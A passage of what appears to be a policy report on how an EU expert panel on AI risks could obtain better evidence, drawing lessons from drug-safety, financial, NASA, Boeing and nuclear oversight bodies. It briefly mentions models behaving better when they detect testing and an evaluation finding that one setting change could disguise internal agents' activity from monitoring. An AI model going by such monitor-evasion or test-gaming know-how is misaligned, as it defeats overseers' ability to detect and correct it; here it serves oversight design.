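Deciding what to do about the drug required a better estimate of the size of the risk. Suppose 1% of patients would have a heart attack on another drug (an invented figure). Among a million patients, an odds ratio of 1.43 would mean roughly 4,200 extra heart attacks, and a ratio of 1.09 would mean roughly 900. A warning might be sensible in both cases, but taking the drug off the market is much easier to justify if the higher ratio is right.

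Patient-level records help with that second question, but they didn't settle it in either case. They revealed missing heart attacks and poorly verified pneumonia, but there were still few events, and experts still had to decide which patients to include. The AI panel should expect a provider's logs to have similar limits. They may correct a count without ending the disagreement about what it means.

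The oseltamivir case also shows that an outsider who can't see the evidence for a reassuring claim has good reason to doubt it, but no reason to believe the opposite. If a provider says its monitoring stops nearly all cyberattacks but publishes no figures, the panel can fairly call the claim unsupported. It would need other evidence to say that the monitoring fails.

These outsiders also had far better partial data than the AI panel usually has. Nissen and Wolski had event counts for both groups in dozens of randomised trials, while the summaries that AI companies publish may contain no counts. The rosiglitazone case is therefore evidence that outsiders can do a lot with good summaries, but much weaker evidence that they can rely on whatever companies choose to publish.

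### Where the comparison with AI fails

Medicine has fairly well-defined outcomes. Side-effect reports use a standard dictionary with more than 80,000 terms at its most detailed level, and deaths are easy to classify, even if researchers sometimes fail to find them in the files. No comparable dictionary exists for AI incidents. If an agent reaches the internet during a test, one company might count it as a loss of control, while another might call it a configuration error. This makes it much harder for the panel to add up incidents or compare providers.

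Unclear definitions matter less when the event is dramatic. Researchers needed thousands of patients to detect a modest increase in heart attacks from rosiglitazone, because heart attacks are common without the drug. AI agents don't normally break into companies, so one confirmed case is enough to show that they can. The panel needs a comparison group mainly for risks such as help with biological weapons, where it has to judge how much further an attacker gets with the model than without it.

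Drug companies must run trials before they can sell a medicine. When GSK and Roche withheld the details, the trials still existed, and outsiders could eventually ask for them by name. Providers that sign the Code must test their models too, but they can largely choose how, and few of their tests resemble a randomised trial. The panel may therefore ask for a measurement that nobody has made, in which case more access wouldn't help unless the AI Office ran its own evaluation.

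However, the panel can run experiments that drug researchers can't. A panel member can send a released model thousands of queries in an afternoon, while no outside academic could have tested rosiglitazone on 27,000 patients that quickly. These tests are much cheaper than a clinical trial, but their results can be harder to trust because a model may detect that it is being tested and behave better.

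The speed of change probably makes the biggest difference. Rosiglitazone was the same molecule in 2020 as in 1999, so evidence about it could build up for two decades. RECORD alone took nine years from the regulator's request to the final results. A frontier model may be out of date in months, and its provider can change the safeguards overnight. By the time the panel had measured a risk as carefully as researchers measured rosiglitazone's, few people might still be using the model.

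Rapid change is less of an obstacle to raising an alarm, because that may need only days of testing. Some evidence about a model should also apply to its successor, since companies often reuse training methods. PRAC already handles related products together. In 2025 it examined one signal for six cell therapies against cancer and recommended new product information. The AI panel could use evidence about similar models in the same way, though its alert would have to name each model.

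## What expert bodies in finance, spaceflight, aviation and nuclear power could establish

Experts who oversee banks, spacecraft, airliners and reactors have few disasters to count, so their work is more like the AI panel's than that of drug-safety committees, which can count side effects by the thousand. Four such bodies had very different access. The EU's financial risk board sees mostly aggregate data, while NASA's safety panel could question engineers and managers. A review of Boeing drew on thousands of pages of company documents, and the US reactor committee examines a power plant before anyone may run it. In each case, the useful questions are what the experts could see, what they flagged and how early, and what followed.

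### The European Systemic Risk Board

The EU created the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) in 2010, after the financial crisis, to look for dangers to the EU's financial system as a whole. It leaves individual banks to their supervisors. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010) defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously harm the economy and the single market. Unlike an alert under the AI Act, an ESRB warning doesn't have to start from one company's product.

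The president of the European Central Bank (ECB) chairs the ESRB, and the heads of national central banks hold most of the votes on its General Board. Many of those who vote on a warning therefore run institutions that may have to respond to it. Of up to 37 voting members, only three come from the ESRB's scientific committee of outside experts. That committee is the nearest counterpart to the AI panel, but it gives advice only when the ESRB's chair or General Board asks. The ESRB is therefore less independent than the AI panel, though probably harder to ignore.

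#### Warnings and recommendations

An ESRB warning describes a risk. A recommendation also proposes a remedy and must set a timetable. The ESRB addresses both to public authorities, such as governments and supervisors, and not to banks.

The duty to "act or explain" applies only to the ESRB's recommendations. An authority that receives one must report what it has done, and justify anything it hasn't done, to the ESRB, the European Parliament, the Council of the EU (where national governments meet) and the Commission. If the ESRB finds the justification inadequate, it tells Parliament and the Council. If the recommendation is public, Parliament can also invite the ESRB's chair to explain that finding at a hearing. The ESRB can't fine anyone. An authority that receives a warning doesn't have to respond, although the ESRB must monitor what it does.

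Even a confidential warning goes to Parliament, the Council and the Commission, so the authority that receives it can't shelve it in secret. But the AI Office can close an alert without telling EU governments.

The ESRB can also adopt a warning with the votes of a smaller share of its members. Two-thirds of its voting members must attend, and a simple majority of those present is enough. If 25 of 37 attend, 13 votes are enough, or 35% of the full membership. The AI panel always needs 31 of 60, or 52%. For the ESRB to adopt a recommendation or publish anything, it needs two-thirds of the votes cast. Its members can therefore warn an authority more easily in private than in public. The AI panel's rules don't distinguish between private and public warnings.

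#### Totals and single firms

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) gets its data from other authorities because it cannot demand it from banks. Its decision on data collection (European Systemic Risk Board, 2015) provided for two kinds of aggregated information, regular data and data it requests as needed. The AI panel, by contrast, gets no regular figures on, for example, how many accounts AI companies close for attempted cyberattacks.

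If the ESRB wants new information, it must first check existing statistics. It then asks the three EU authorities that oversee banking, insurance and securities markets. If they can't provide the information in time, the ESRB can ask central banks, national supervisors and statistics offices, and finally the country concerned.

Data about a single firm are harder to get. The ESRB has to explain why the firm matters to the whole system and why it needs the data in current market conditions. If the data come from supervision, it must also consult the relevant EU authority, which can send the request back if it seems unjustified or disproportionate. Once the ESRB justifies the request further, whoever holds the data must hand them over if they have legal access to them. The authority can apparently only delay a request, whereas the AI Office can refuse one.

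Aggregated data can hide the risk that a warning needs to identify. Suppose ten banks of equal size have an average capital ratio (roughly, the cushion that absorbs their losses) of 12%. All ten might be at 12%, or nine might be at 13% and one at 3%, which is close to failure. If the other nine have lent that bank a lot of money, there is a systemic risk that the average doesn't show.

The ECB asked for procedures on firm-level data that were less restrictive and better suited to the ESRB's needs, according to Parltrack, a site that follows EU legislation. The current rules still require the ESRB to justify each request. An amendment in 2025, about 15 years after the ESRB was created, made it easier for the ESRB to share data with other authorities and requires it to report by November 2027 on any laws that still prevent such exchanges.

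#### The property warnings

Home loans are a good subject for a body that sees mostly aggregate data, because the danger usually builds up across a whole country as prices rise, households borrow more and banks lend more freely. This can happen without any bank hiding anything. The European Systemic Risk Board has published three rounds of country-specific warnings and recommendations on housing.

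| Published | Warnings | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| **November 2016** | Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Sweden, UK | None |
| **September 2019** | Czechia, France, Germany, Iceland, Norway | Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Sweden |
| **February 2022** | Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary, Liechtenstein, Slovakia | Austria, Germany |

The ESRB issued its first warnings without complete data, evidently considering patchy totals good enough to raise a concern. That same autumn, it recommended that countries close gaps in their property statistics, because many lacked comparable figures on matters such as loan size relative to borrowers' income. In 2019 it gave them more time to do so.

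Of the eight countries in the first round, six received a recommendation three years later, Austria received one in 2022, and the UK received none. The ESRB therefore seems to have concluded that a warning alone had not been enough in seven of the eight, and that they still had more to do. They had not necessarily ignored the warnings, since several took some measures and a risk can grow faster than the response to it.

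German supervisors took more than two years to announce a response to the ESRB's warning of September 2019. In January 2022, shortly before the ESRB published its recommendation, they announced that banks would have to hold extra capital against home loans by February 2023. By then interest rates had risen and house prices had begun to fall. Prices fell by about 8% on average in 2023.

No banking crisis followed. The extra capital may have helped, or the banks might have coped without it. Nobody can easily tell a warning that helped prevent a crisis from one that was never needed, and the same will be true of many alerts about AI.

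#### The general warning of September 2022

On 22 September 2022, the European Systemic Risk Board (2022) adopted a warning about vulnerabilities across the EU financial system. It was the first general warning since the ESRB's creation, according to a speech distributed by Publicnow (2022). The MFSA, Malta's financial regulator, summarises the ESRB's main concern as several severe risks that could occur at once and worsen each other. The likelihood of extreme scenarios had risen since the start of the year, partly because of the war in Ukraine. The Riksbank's *ESRB warns about vulnerabilities in the EU financial system* (2022) reports that the ESRB called on the sector to preserve or strengthen its resilience.

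That advice was sensible but hard to disagree with, and by September 2022 most people in finance already knew about the war, inflation and rising interest rates. The ESRB added an official judgement that these risks might combine, which could help a supervisor justify an unpopular capital requirement, but it added much less about where the trouble would start.

On 28 September, the day before the ESRB published its warning, the Bank of England had to buy British government bonds to stop a spiral of forced sales by pension funds that had borrowed against them. Many of the investment funds involved were based in Ireland and Luxembourg. The episode broadly fits the warning, but the warning was too general to give supervisors much reason to look at those funds before any others. To single them out, somebody needed data on particular funds and a reason to examine them.

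The AI panel couldn't easily issue an alert this broad. One benefit is that the AI Office is less likely to receive warnings that almost any response would satisfy.

### NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel

Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel to advise NASA's head on safety after a fire during a 1967 ground test killed three Apollo astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes the nine-member panel as "technically" independent. NASA staff supported its work, and up to four members could be NASA employees, although few had been in recent years.

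The NASA panel had excellent access compared with the AI panel. Its members talked to astronauts, engineers and contractors, reviewed internal studies and watched simulations, and they regularly thanked NASA for its cooperation. But they couldn't order NASA to do anything, and NASA's head could decide how much notice to take of them.

#### What the members had warned of

The safety panel spotted complacency early. In 1995 an outside committee described the space shuttle as mature and recommended less NASA oversight. The panel replied that this attitude "may lead to serious mishaps", according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003). NASA followed the committee's advice and handed much of the shuttle's operation to a single contractor. A year later, the panel reviewed the contract and concluded that the streamlining had not created unacceptable risks.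 The accident board later wrote that these "passing grades" had proved temporary.

By 2001 the members of the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel were worried again. That September their chair, Richard Blomberg, told a Senate subcommittee that planning and investment for the ageing shuttle didn't match its future risk (testimony in SpaceNews, 2001). In its *Annual Report for 2001* (2002), the panel concluded that safety had "not yet been compromised" but that the members' concerns had "never been greater". They thought NASA was flying safely but was paying for it with money meant for future safety.

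They backed this up with many specific observations, including these:

- NASA had cancelled or delayed upgrades that would have reduced the risk to astronauts.
- About 1,500 shuttle drawings each had more than ten changes that nobody had yet drawn in. The aerospace industry normally allows no more than five.
- Boeing was moving its shuttle engineers from California to Texas and Florida, and far fewer experienced people than expected had agreed to go.
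- NASA decided how thoroughly to investigate a mishap mainly by the damage it had done, and seldom by the damage it could have done.

Richard Blomberg, former chair of the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, told the House of Representatives in April 2002 that NASA was "planting the seeds for future danger" (*Statement of Richard Blomberg, Former Chair, Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel*). He called this the strongest safety concern the panel had voiced in his 15 years with it. He said he wasn't worried about the current flight, the next or perhaps the one after that. The space shuttle *Columbia* was lost on the fourth flight after the one then under way.

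#### What they missed

A piece of insulating foam broke off *Columbia*'s fuel tank during launch in January 2003 and damaged the left wing. The shuttle broke apart on its return on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. Foam had hit shuttles many times before. Yet the safety panel did not include foam among the issues it called "pivotal" in its report for 2001 or in the next one.

The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel finished its next report, the *Annual Report for 2002* (2003), just before the *Columbia* accident. The report calls the flight readiness review, in which managers decide whether a shuttle is fit to launch, "disciplined and complete", and says the members saw no sign that staff were reluctant to raise concerns. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that this process had missed the danger signals in the history of foam loss. After foam hit a booster in October 2002,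 managers cleared the next flight by restating old arguments, reasoning that the official who led *Columbia*'s mission managers later described as "lousy".

Experts with so much access probably missed this partly because NASA's own records understated it. The agency's main problem database included only the foam strikes that NASA had formally declared anomalies, so a member who searched it would have found only part of the trend. Other records were too numerous to be much use. NASA kept a list of 5,396 shuttle hazards, and it had granted waivers for 3,233 of the most critical items. More than 36% of those waivers had gone unreviewed for ten years. An AI company's logs could have both problems. If engineers don't record near misses as incidents, the AI panel won't find them by asking for incidents.

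Still, the members got closer than this suggests. The engineers who assessed the damage to *Columbia* while it was in orbit belonged to the Boeing operation that had just moved. In October 2002, NASA had predicted that the move would raise the risk to shuttle flights until the end of 2003. The safety panel had flagged that weakness ten months before the accident, but on this point it said in its next report only that qualified replacements were in training. The members also warned in that report that NASA's safety offices no longer had independent funding and reporting lines, and that the agency tended to fix symptoms instead of looking for causes. The accident board reached similar conclusions after a much larger investigation.

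Perhaps their most useful point was that mishaps should be judged by the damage they could have done. If NASA had judged foam strikes this way, it would have had a reason to investigate one properly before *Columbia*'s final flight. The EU's Code of Practice has a similar gap on near misses.

#### How much influence they had

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board described the safety panel as "independent, but often not very influential". NASA had acted on some of the panel's advice, for example by extending its planning for the shuttle and starting to update the drawings. But it approved few of the proposed safety upgrades, which cost more. Those upgrades wouldn't have prevented the foam strike, so NASA's refusal to fund most of them didn't cause the Columbia accident.

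NASA also had some control over who sat on the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel. In April 2001 it adopted a new charter that required members to rotate, and soon after it asked five of the nine to step down. The panel reported "significant upheaval" and delayed work, though it already had a succession plan and soon filled the places. There is no good evidence that NASA wanted to silence anyone, and new members can be an improvement, but NASA was still able to replace most of the people who had been warning it.

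On 23 September 2003, NASA announced that all nine members of its Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel and both of the panel's consultants had resigned. FlightGlobal and CBS News' *NASA Safety Panel Members Quit* both link the resignations to criticism from the accident board and Congress. The chair, Shirley McCarty, wrote that the resignations would give NASA and Congress "freedom to revitalize the Panel", according to NASA's *Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel members resign* (2003). At least one member, Art Zygielbaum, was angrier. He said NASA was doing little about safety flaws on the space station, just as it had ignored problems before the accident, according to a *Houston Chronicle* report quoted by NASA Watch (2003).

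NASA gave the group a new charter within two months. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *First Quarterly Report* (2004) explains that members would now report quarterly instead of annually, and would send NASA the results of special assessments immediately. Spaceflight Now's *NASA names new safety advisory panel* reports that they could also assign work to NASA's new engineering and safety centre, so they no longer had to rely only on analysis that others had chosen to do.

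### The review of Boeing's safety culture

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In December 2020, Congress passed a law requiring the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), to convene experts to review safety at aircraft makers that certify part of their own work. The FAA lets selected Boeing employees check designs on its behalf, and Congress wanted to know whether those employees could do so without pressure from their managers.

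The experts came from government, universities, unions and the aviation industry. They reviewed more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, used seven surveys, held over 250 interviews and met employees at six sites. Their report of 26 February 2024 has 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

The experts found a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and other employees on safety. Boeing had written procedures for reporting problems, but many employees didn't understand them or weren't sure which channel to use. Some doubted they could speak up without being punished. Boeing had reorganised the unit that checks designs for the FAA, which made interference less likely, but managers could still retaliate through decisions on pay and layoffs.

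Boeing's procedures looked reasonable on paper, so the documents alone would have made the company look much better. The experts learned about the confusion over these procedures mainly from talking to the people who were confused. The AI panel can ask for a provider's documents but can't require the provider's engineers to talk to it.

The review's report did not come until five years and four months after the first of the two crashes. The FAA named the experts only in January 2023, and they began work that March. The report also came too late for the next accident. On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of a 737 MAX in flight over Oregon. Nobody died. Investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel for a repair and put it back without its four bolts. Boeing could find no record of the removal.

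The experts did not set out to investigate particular accidents, and they didn't predict this one. Their brief was mostly about safety culture and the checking of designs rather than bolts. But their findings describe a company in which such a mistake would be less surprising. They might have been more useful a year earlier, although it is hard to know whether Boeing would have fixed its factory procedures in time.

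The FAA limited 737 MAX production in January 2024, a month before the report came out. Two days after publication, the FAA gave Boeing 90 days to produce a plan for improving quality and told the company to take the experts' findings into account. The accident probably did more than the report to cause this pressure, but the FAA already had the experts' detailed list of problems when it needed one. An AI alert could be similarly useful if a serious incident followed, even if the AI Office had done little with the alert until then.

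### The reactor committee, and experts inside the licensing process

By law, the US Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reviews every application to build or run a commercial nuclear power plant, so it can ask questions without first noticing a problem. Members see the applicant's safety analysis and the regulator's assessment of it, and they can question both sides, in closed session if the material is confidential. They then send a public letter to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which makes the decision. They have no veto, but the regulator can't issue the licence until it has their report.

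The committee got this position because the authorities had ignored it. In June 1956 it reviewed the Fermi reactor planned near Detroit and concluded that there wasn't enough information to be sure the plant could operate there without endangering the public. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, didn't publish the committee's letter and approved construction two months later. After an outcry, Congress passed a law in 1957 that made the committee's reviews compulsory and its reports public.

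In October 1966 some of the fuel in the Fermi reactor melted when a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant. The public was not harmed. The committee had said, correctly, that nobody knew enough to rule out an accident. It hadn't predicted the loose metal or claimed that an accident was likely.

The committee's more recent review of a small reactor designed by the company NuScale went better. In 2020, members pressed the company on whether water low in boron could flow into the core during emergency cooling. Boron absorbs neutrons and so dampens the nuclear reaction. NuScale changed the design before the regulator approved it later that year. The change was still fairly cheap because nobody had built the reactor yet.

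Each committee review takes time from the applicant and the regulator's staff, and repeats some of the staff's work. Reactor designs change slowly enough for a committee to study them for months, but frontier models may not. The committee also sees a reactor mainly on paper, so it can miss problems in a control room or factory.

The US government has tried to shrink the committee's role. An executive order of May 2025 required the regulator to cut the committee's staff and functions to the minimum the law requires, and to focus the committee's licensing reviews on issues that are truly new or noteworthy. The order also set an 18-month deadline for decisions on new reactors. It left in place the reviews required by statute, which only Congress can remove.

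There is a reasonable case for reviewing the tenth copy of a reactor less thoroughly than the first. But somebody has to decide in advance which issues are new, and a familiar part can cause trouble in an unfamiliar place. An expert body with guaranteed access can therefore keep all its legal rights and still lose much of its value if it no longer has the people or time to use them.

### Failures of information and failures to act

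| Body | What it could see | What it flagged | How early | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ESRB, on German housing** | National totals; single-firm data only with special justification | Household debt and house prices | Over two years before prices fell | New capital rules, due after the fall began |
| **NASA's safety panel** | Staff, studies and sites | Tight budgets, lost skills and weak safety offices, but not foam as a pivotal issue | 10 to 17 months before the accident | Some changes; NASA deferred most upgrades |
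| **Boeing review** | 4,000 pages of documents, surveys and over 250 interviews | Confused reporting and fear of retaliation | Years after two crashes, 52 days after the next accident | The FAA used the findings when it demanded a plan |
| **Reactor committee, on Fermi** | The application, before construction | Too little evidence that the plant was safe | Ten years before the fuel melted | The authorities approved it anyway; Congress then changed the law |

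This table can't give a reliable success rate, since these cases are well known partly because something went wrong. Few people would still read the NASA panel's report for 2001 if *Columbia* had landed safely. A fair count would include every warning that was not followed by harm and every danger that experts quietly fixed.

A committee that warns often will also seem to have predicted most accidents, even if its members are guessing. If it expressed grave concern in 30 years out of 35, there would be an 86% chance that it had done so in the year of any given accident. Blomberg's warning is somewhat better evidence, because he called it the strongest in 15 years. But it is still one case, and people remember it because of the accident.

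The cases help distinguish two ways a warning system can fail. One is a failure of information, where the people in charge would have acted differently if the experts had known more or told them sooner. The other is a failure to act, where they knew enough but chose not to act or took too long. More access to data can help with the first but does little about the second.

Fermi was mostly a failure to act, since the committee had stated clearly what was missing and the authorities went ahead anyway. NASA's refusal to pay for most of the upgrades was also a failure to act, although refusing may sometimes be right when money is short. The foam looks more like a failure of information, because the experts had access to NASA but didn't see how serious the pattern was. Germany had the ESRB's analysis but was slow to act on it. The Boeing review is harder to classify because its information came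 late, but Congress and the FAA had taken more than two years to get the experts started.

The two kinds of failure can also reinforce each other, as they did during *Columbia*'s last flight. Engineers saw on film that foam had hit the shuttle and asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers refused. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the engineers then had to prove there was a danger without the images that could have shown it. The AI panel would be in much the same position if the AI Office refused its request for a company's records.

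## Ways to give the panel better evidence, and their costs

The EU could give the panel better evidence in several ways, from passing on documents that the AI Office already holds to placing evaluators inside AI companies. Some would only require the Office to change its practice. Others would require amending the panel's Implementing Regulation, which the Commission can do with the approval of national governments but without a vote in the European Parliament. The slowest would require amending the AI Act.

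The table gives a rough judgement of seven changes, using the three tests for a credible warning: noticing a risk, supporting the claim and convincing others.

| Change | Test it helps most | What it needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Automatic sharing of safety reports and incident notices** | Noticing | New practice; an amended Regulation to make it a right | Confidentiality |
| **Secure reading rooms** | Supporting | New practice for reports the Office holds; an amended Regulation for replies to requests | Staff and travel |
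| **A guaranteed number of information requests** | Supporting | An amended Regulation | The Office's staff time |
| **Evaluators inside companies who report to the panel** | Noticing and supporting | The company's consent, or a change to the Act | Staff, security and independence |
| **Randomly timed checks** | Noticing | The company's consent, or probably a change to the Act | Staff and security |
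| **Protected contact with whistleblowers** | Noticing | New practice through the Office; probably new law for direct contact | Confidentiality, and staff to check tips |
| **Published reasons for closing an alert** | Convincing | New practice; an amended Regulation to make it a duty | A little staff time |

### Sharing what the AI Office already has

Of the seven options, automatic sharing probably brings the most benefit for the work involved, because the companies have already written the documents and sent them to the Office. Panel members could read test results that the public summaries leave out and compare incidents across companies.

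The panel's sixty part-time experts could divide the reports among themselves. Suppose six providers each have four models on sale and update the report on each model twice a year, which makes 48 reports a year. If two members read each report, the average member would read fewer than two a year. Members could also claim a fee for this work if the Office formally requested it.

Confidentiality is a bigger problem. If each reader has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking a given report (an invented figure), the risk of a leak is 0.2% with two readers and about 6% with 60. Assigning a few readers to each report therefore makes more sense than sending every report to everyone.

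Companies might also write less candidly for a larger audience. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) mentions a case in which a US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. A company's lawyers will have such cases in mind when they edit a Model Report, though the Code's requirement to include every relevant test result limits how much they can cut.

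A secure reading room would let more panel members see company evidence at less risk. In US patent cases, according to Charnock and colleagues, experts read the other side's source code on secured computers which that side provides. They can't take copies, and someone logs every inspection. A similar room in Brussels could let all 60 members read the evidence before they vote on an alert. Only the rapporteur and two contributors may now see a company's reply to a request, so the Commission would have to amend the Regulation first.

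Members would have to travel to the room, and they couldn't easily analyse data there with their own tools. But if the Office kept the files until it had dealt with the alert, a rapporteur could recheck a number the provider disputed, which the researchers who miscounted deaths in the rosiglitazone trials couldn't do.

### Guaranteed requests and random checks

A guarantee of, say, four information requests a year would help most in borderline cases, where a busy Office might otherwise refuse. The Act would still require each request to be necessary and proportionate, so the Office would have to turn down any that was plainly too broad. With so many combinations of provider and risk to cover, members would be more likely to run out of requests by spring than to use up spare ones on weak questions each December.

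Random checks are meant to solve a different problem, which is that a company can prepare for a visit if it knows the date. Charnock and colleagues point out that inspectors of nuclear material, drug factories and British food businesses all make unannounced visits. Suppose a company's monitoring of its own AI agents fails for 30 days in a year. A check on a known date would probably miss this, since the company would make sure that everything worked that day. Four checks on random days would have a 29% chance of catching the failure while it lasted:

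1 − (335/365)^4 ≈ 0.29

Inspectors would need about eight surprise visits for an even chance of catching a 30-day gap in the logs as it happened. Looking at past records as well would work much better, because the gap would be visible whenever they came. Surprise visits are most useful for things that leave no record, such as whether staff follow the written procedure.

These visits would be expensive. Inspectors need vetting, secure devices and supervision, and a company might have to pause or change a large training run to accommodate them. Few companies are likely to volunteer. The Act lets the Commission evaluate a model only on certain grounds, which do not include a company's turn in an inspection schedule.

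### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works for an outside organisation but has access to a company's systems, staff and documents much as an employee would. METR ran the first pilot in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors its internal AI agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, the evaluator found that changing a single setting made the agents' activity look like something else, so the monitoring would probably miss it. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic fixed another bug within 24 hours of METR finding it. A panel member who could only query the released model might not have found either problem.

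After the Hugging Face breach, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to host embedded evaluators. More than 100 researchers and other experts, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, then signed an open letter on what would make such work credible, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted companies to:

- use independent evaluators who control their own reports
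- bring in several organisations with different expertise
- let evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms
- protect evaluators from retaliation
- give them the same access as senior staff who do similar work

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations on 16 November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Critics thought the terms fell well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that there are no standards for this work yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships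 over time.

The assessors have been open about the limits. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access from early December that is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access, though Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) reports that Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

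Transluce's terms bar it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the panel's largest blind spot. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and they could also be shared with the panel under a similar agreement. But Charnock and colleagues warn that companies may be less willing to take part voluntarily if evaluators can report to a government body. The panel isn't quite a government body, but the AI Office helps run its secretariat, and a company's lawyers would probably see little difference.

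#### Staff and independence

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a team of six at OpenAI for four months. Keeping six people at each of six providers all year would take 36 people, as many as the AI Office's whole evaluation unit had in July. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each power plant. Two people at each of six providers would be only 12. Each pair could watch for changes and call in specialists, but couldn't do most of the testing.

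Even a large team of embedded evaluators may achieve little. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if nobody considers their findings when deciding how to develop AI.

Evaluators may also lack independence from the companies they assess. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that many evaluation groups are closely tied to the AI industry through their funders and their staff's former jobs. Bak-Coleman's follow-up, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), describes a hypothetical evaluator who writes a favourable report because the company has offered him a job and he wants to be invited back. Banning payment for evaluations wouldn't remove either motive.

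Job offers from the company are the easier problem to address. Some senior US bank examiners have to wait a year before they can work for a bank they supervised. Evaluators could accept a similar rule, although it would make recruitment harder in a field with few qualified people. Evaluators' need for future access is harder to address, because the company can choose someone else next time. The company would lose most of that influence if the AI Office chose the evaluators, but permanently requiring companies to accept the Office's choice would probably take new law.

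The boundary between an evaluator and a contractor can also be unclear. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's project looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. He cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire reportedly declined. Goodfire's work may still make OpenAI's models safer, but the panel should probably give it less weight as independent evidence.

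### What the AI Office is doing about evaluators

The Office has started to work out which evaluators it should trust. In June it invited applications for a workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence (European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026)), and on 15 July it presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the Office wants to develop a system for scoring evaluators. It wants them to know the subject, be able to assess systemic risks, and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants liked the proposal overall but had questions and concerns. The Office published its response in October, describing it as a current view that may change.

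With such scores, the panel could cite a highly rated evaluator's findings in an alert without defending the evaluator's credentials. The scores would help less with the problem Bak-Coleman describes, because the Office can check whether a company pays an evaluator, but financial records don't show whether the evaluator hopes to be invited back.

On 27 November the Office also asked for proposals on embedded evaluations, for an online workshop in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* lists questions for the workshop, including whether evaluators should see training data and internal-only models, how long a company may delay publication, and who should grade the evaluators. The workshop may also cover cooling-off periods and rotating staff. None of the listed questions is about whether evaluators should report to the panel, so a participant would have to raise that.

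According to Uuk, the civil-society groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain wrote the November open letter to EU leaders with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The groups want the EU to be able to verify companies' claims itself. They also want the Commission to follow up its requests for information with its full range of powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

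Verification would make most of the other changes more valuable. A Model Report is the company's own account, even if more panel members read it. Someone has to rerun a few of the tests to find out how far to trust the rest.

### Employees' tips and closed alerts

An employee may know about a problem months before any report mentions it. The simplest change would be for the Office to forward relevant tips to the panel without the sender's name. This wouldn't help an employee who distrusts the Office, or who has already written to it and heard nothing. Contacting a panel member directly would help, but the Code's protection might not cover employees who do that.

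Most panel members are academics with little experience of protecting a source. A technical detail in an alert could identify the one engineer who knew it. The panel would need a secure channel and someone trained to run it, which would cost little compared with placing evaluators in companies. Embedded evaluators may need protection too. Charnock and colleagues recommend that they be able to report serious concerns without retaliation from the company or their own employer.

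Publishing reasons for closing an alert would be the least burdensome of the seven changes, but the Office would have to decide how much to disclose. "The provider's monitoring caught 58 of the 60 attempts" is informative but may be confidential, while "we found the safeguards adequate" is safe to publish but explains very little. The Office could send full reasons to the panel and publish one of a few standard grounds: weak evidence, a risk the provider has already dealt with, a matter outside the Act, or no staff available. The staffing ground is worth including because the Office would be embarrassed to use it.

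### Does the panel need standing access?

These options raise a more basic disagreement about how much the panel itself needs to see.

The case for the present arrangement is that the panel only has to trigger an inquiry by the Office, which has much stronger powers. Company secrets stay with one regulator, and the panel doesn't have to duplicate its work. The Office also talks to companies without waiting for an alert. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* reports that these technical dialogues have been the Office's main tool since 2025, with formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

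But a regulator's powers don't help if it doesn't use them or lacks the skill to do so. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that around the middle of 2026, a Commission spokesperson wouldn't confirm whether the Commission had asked Anthropic for access to its Mythos model. The Office can now demand access, but it still has to decide to do so, and the panel can't trigger an inquiry into a problem it doesn't know about.

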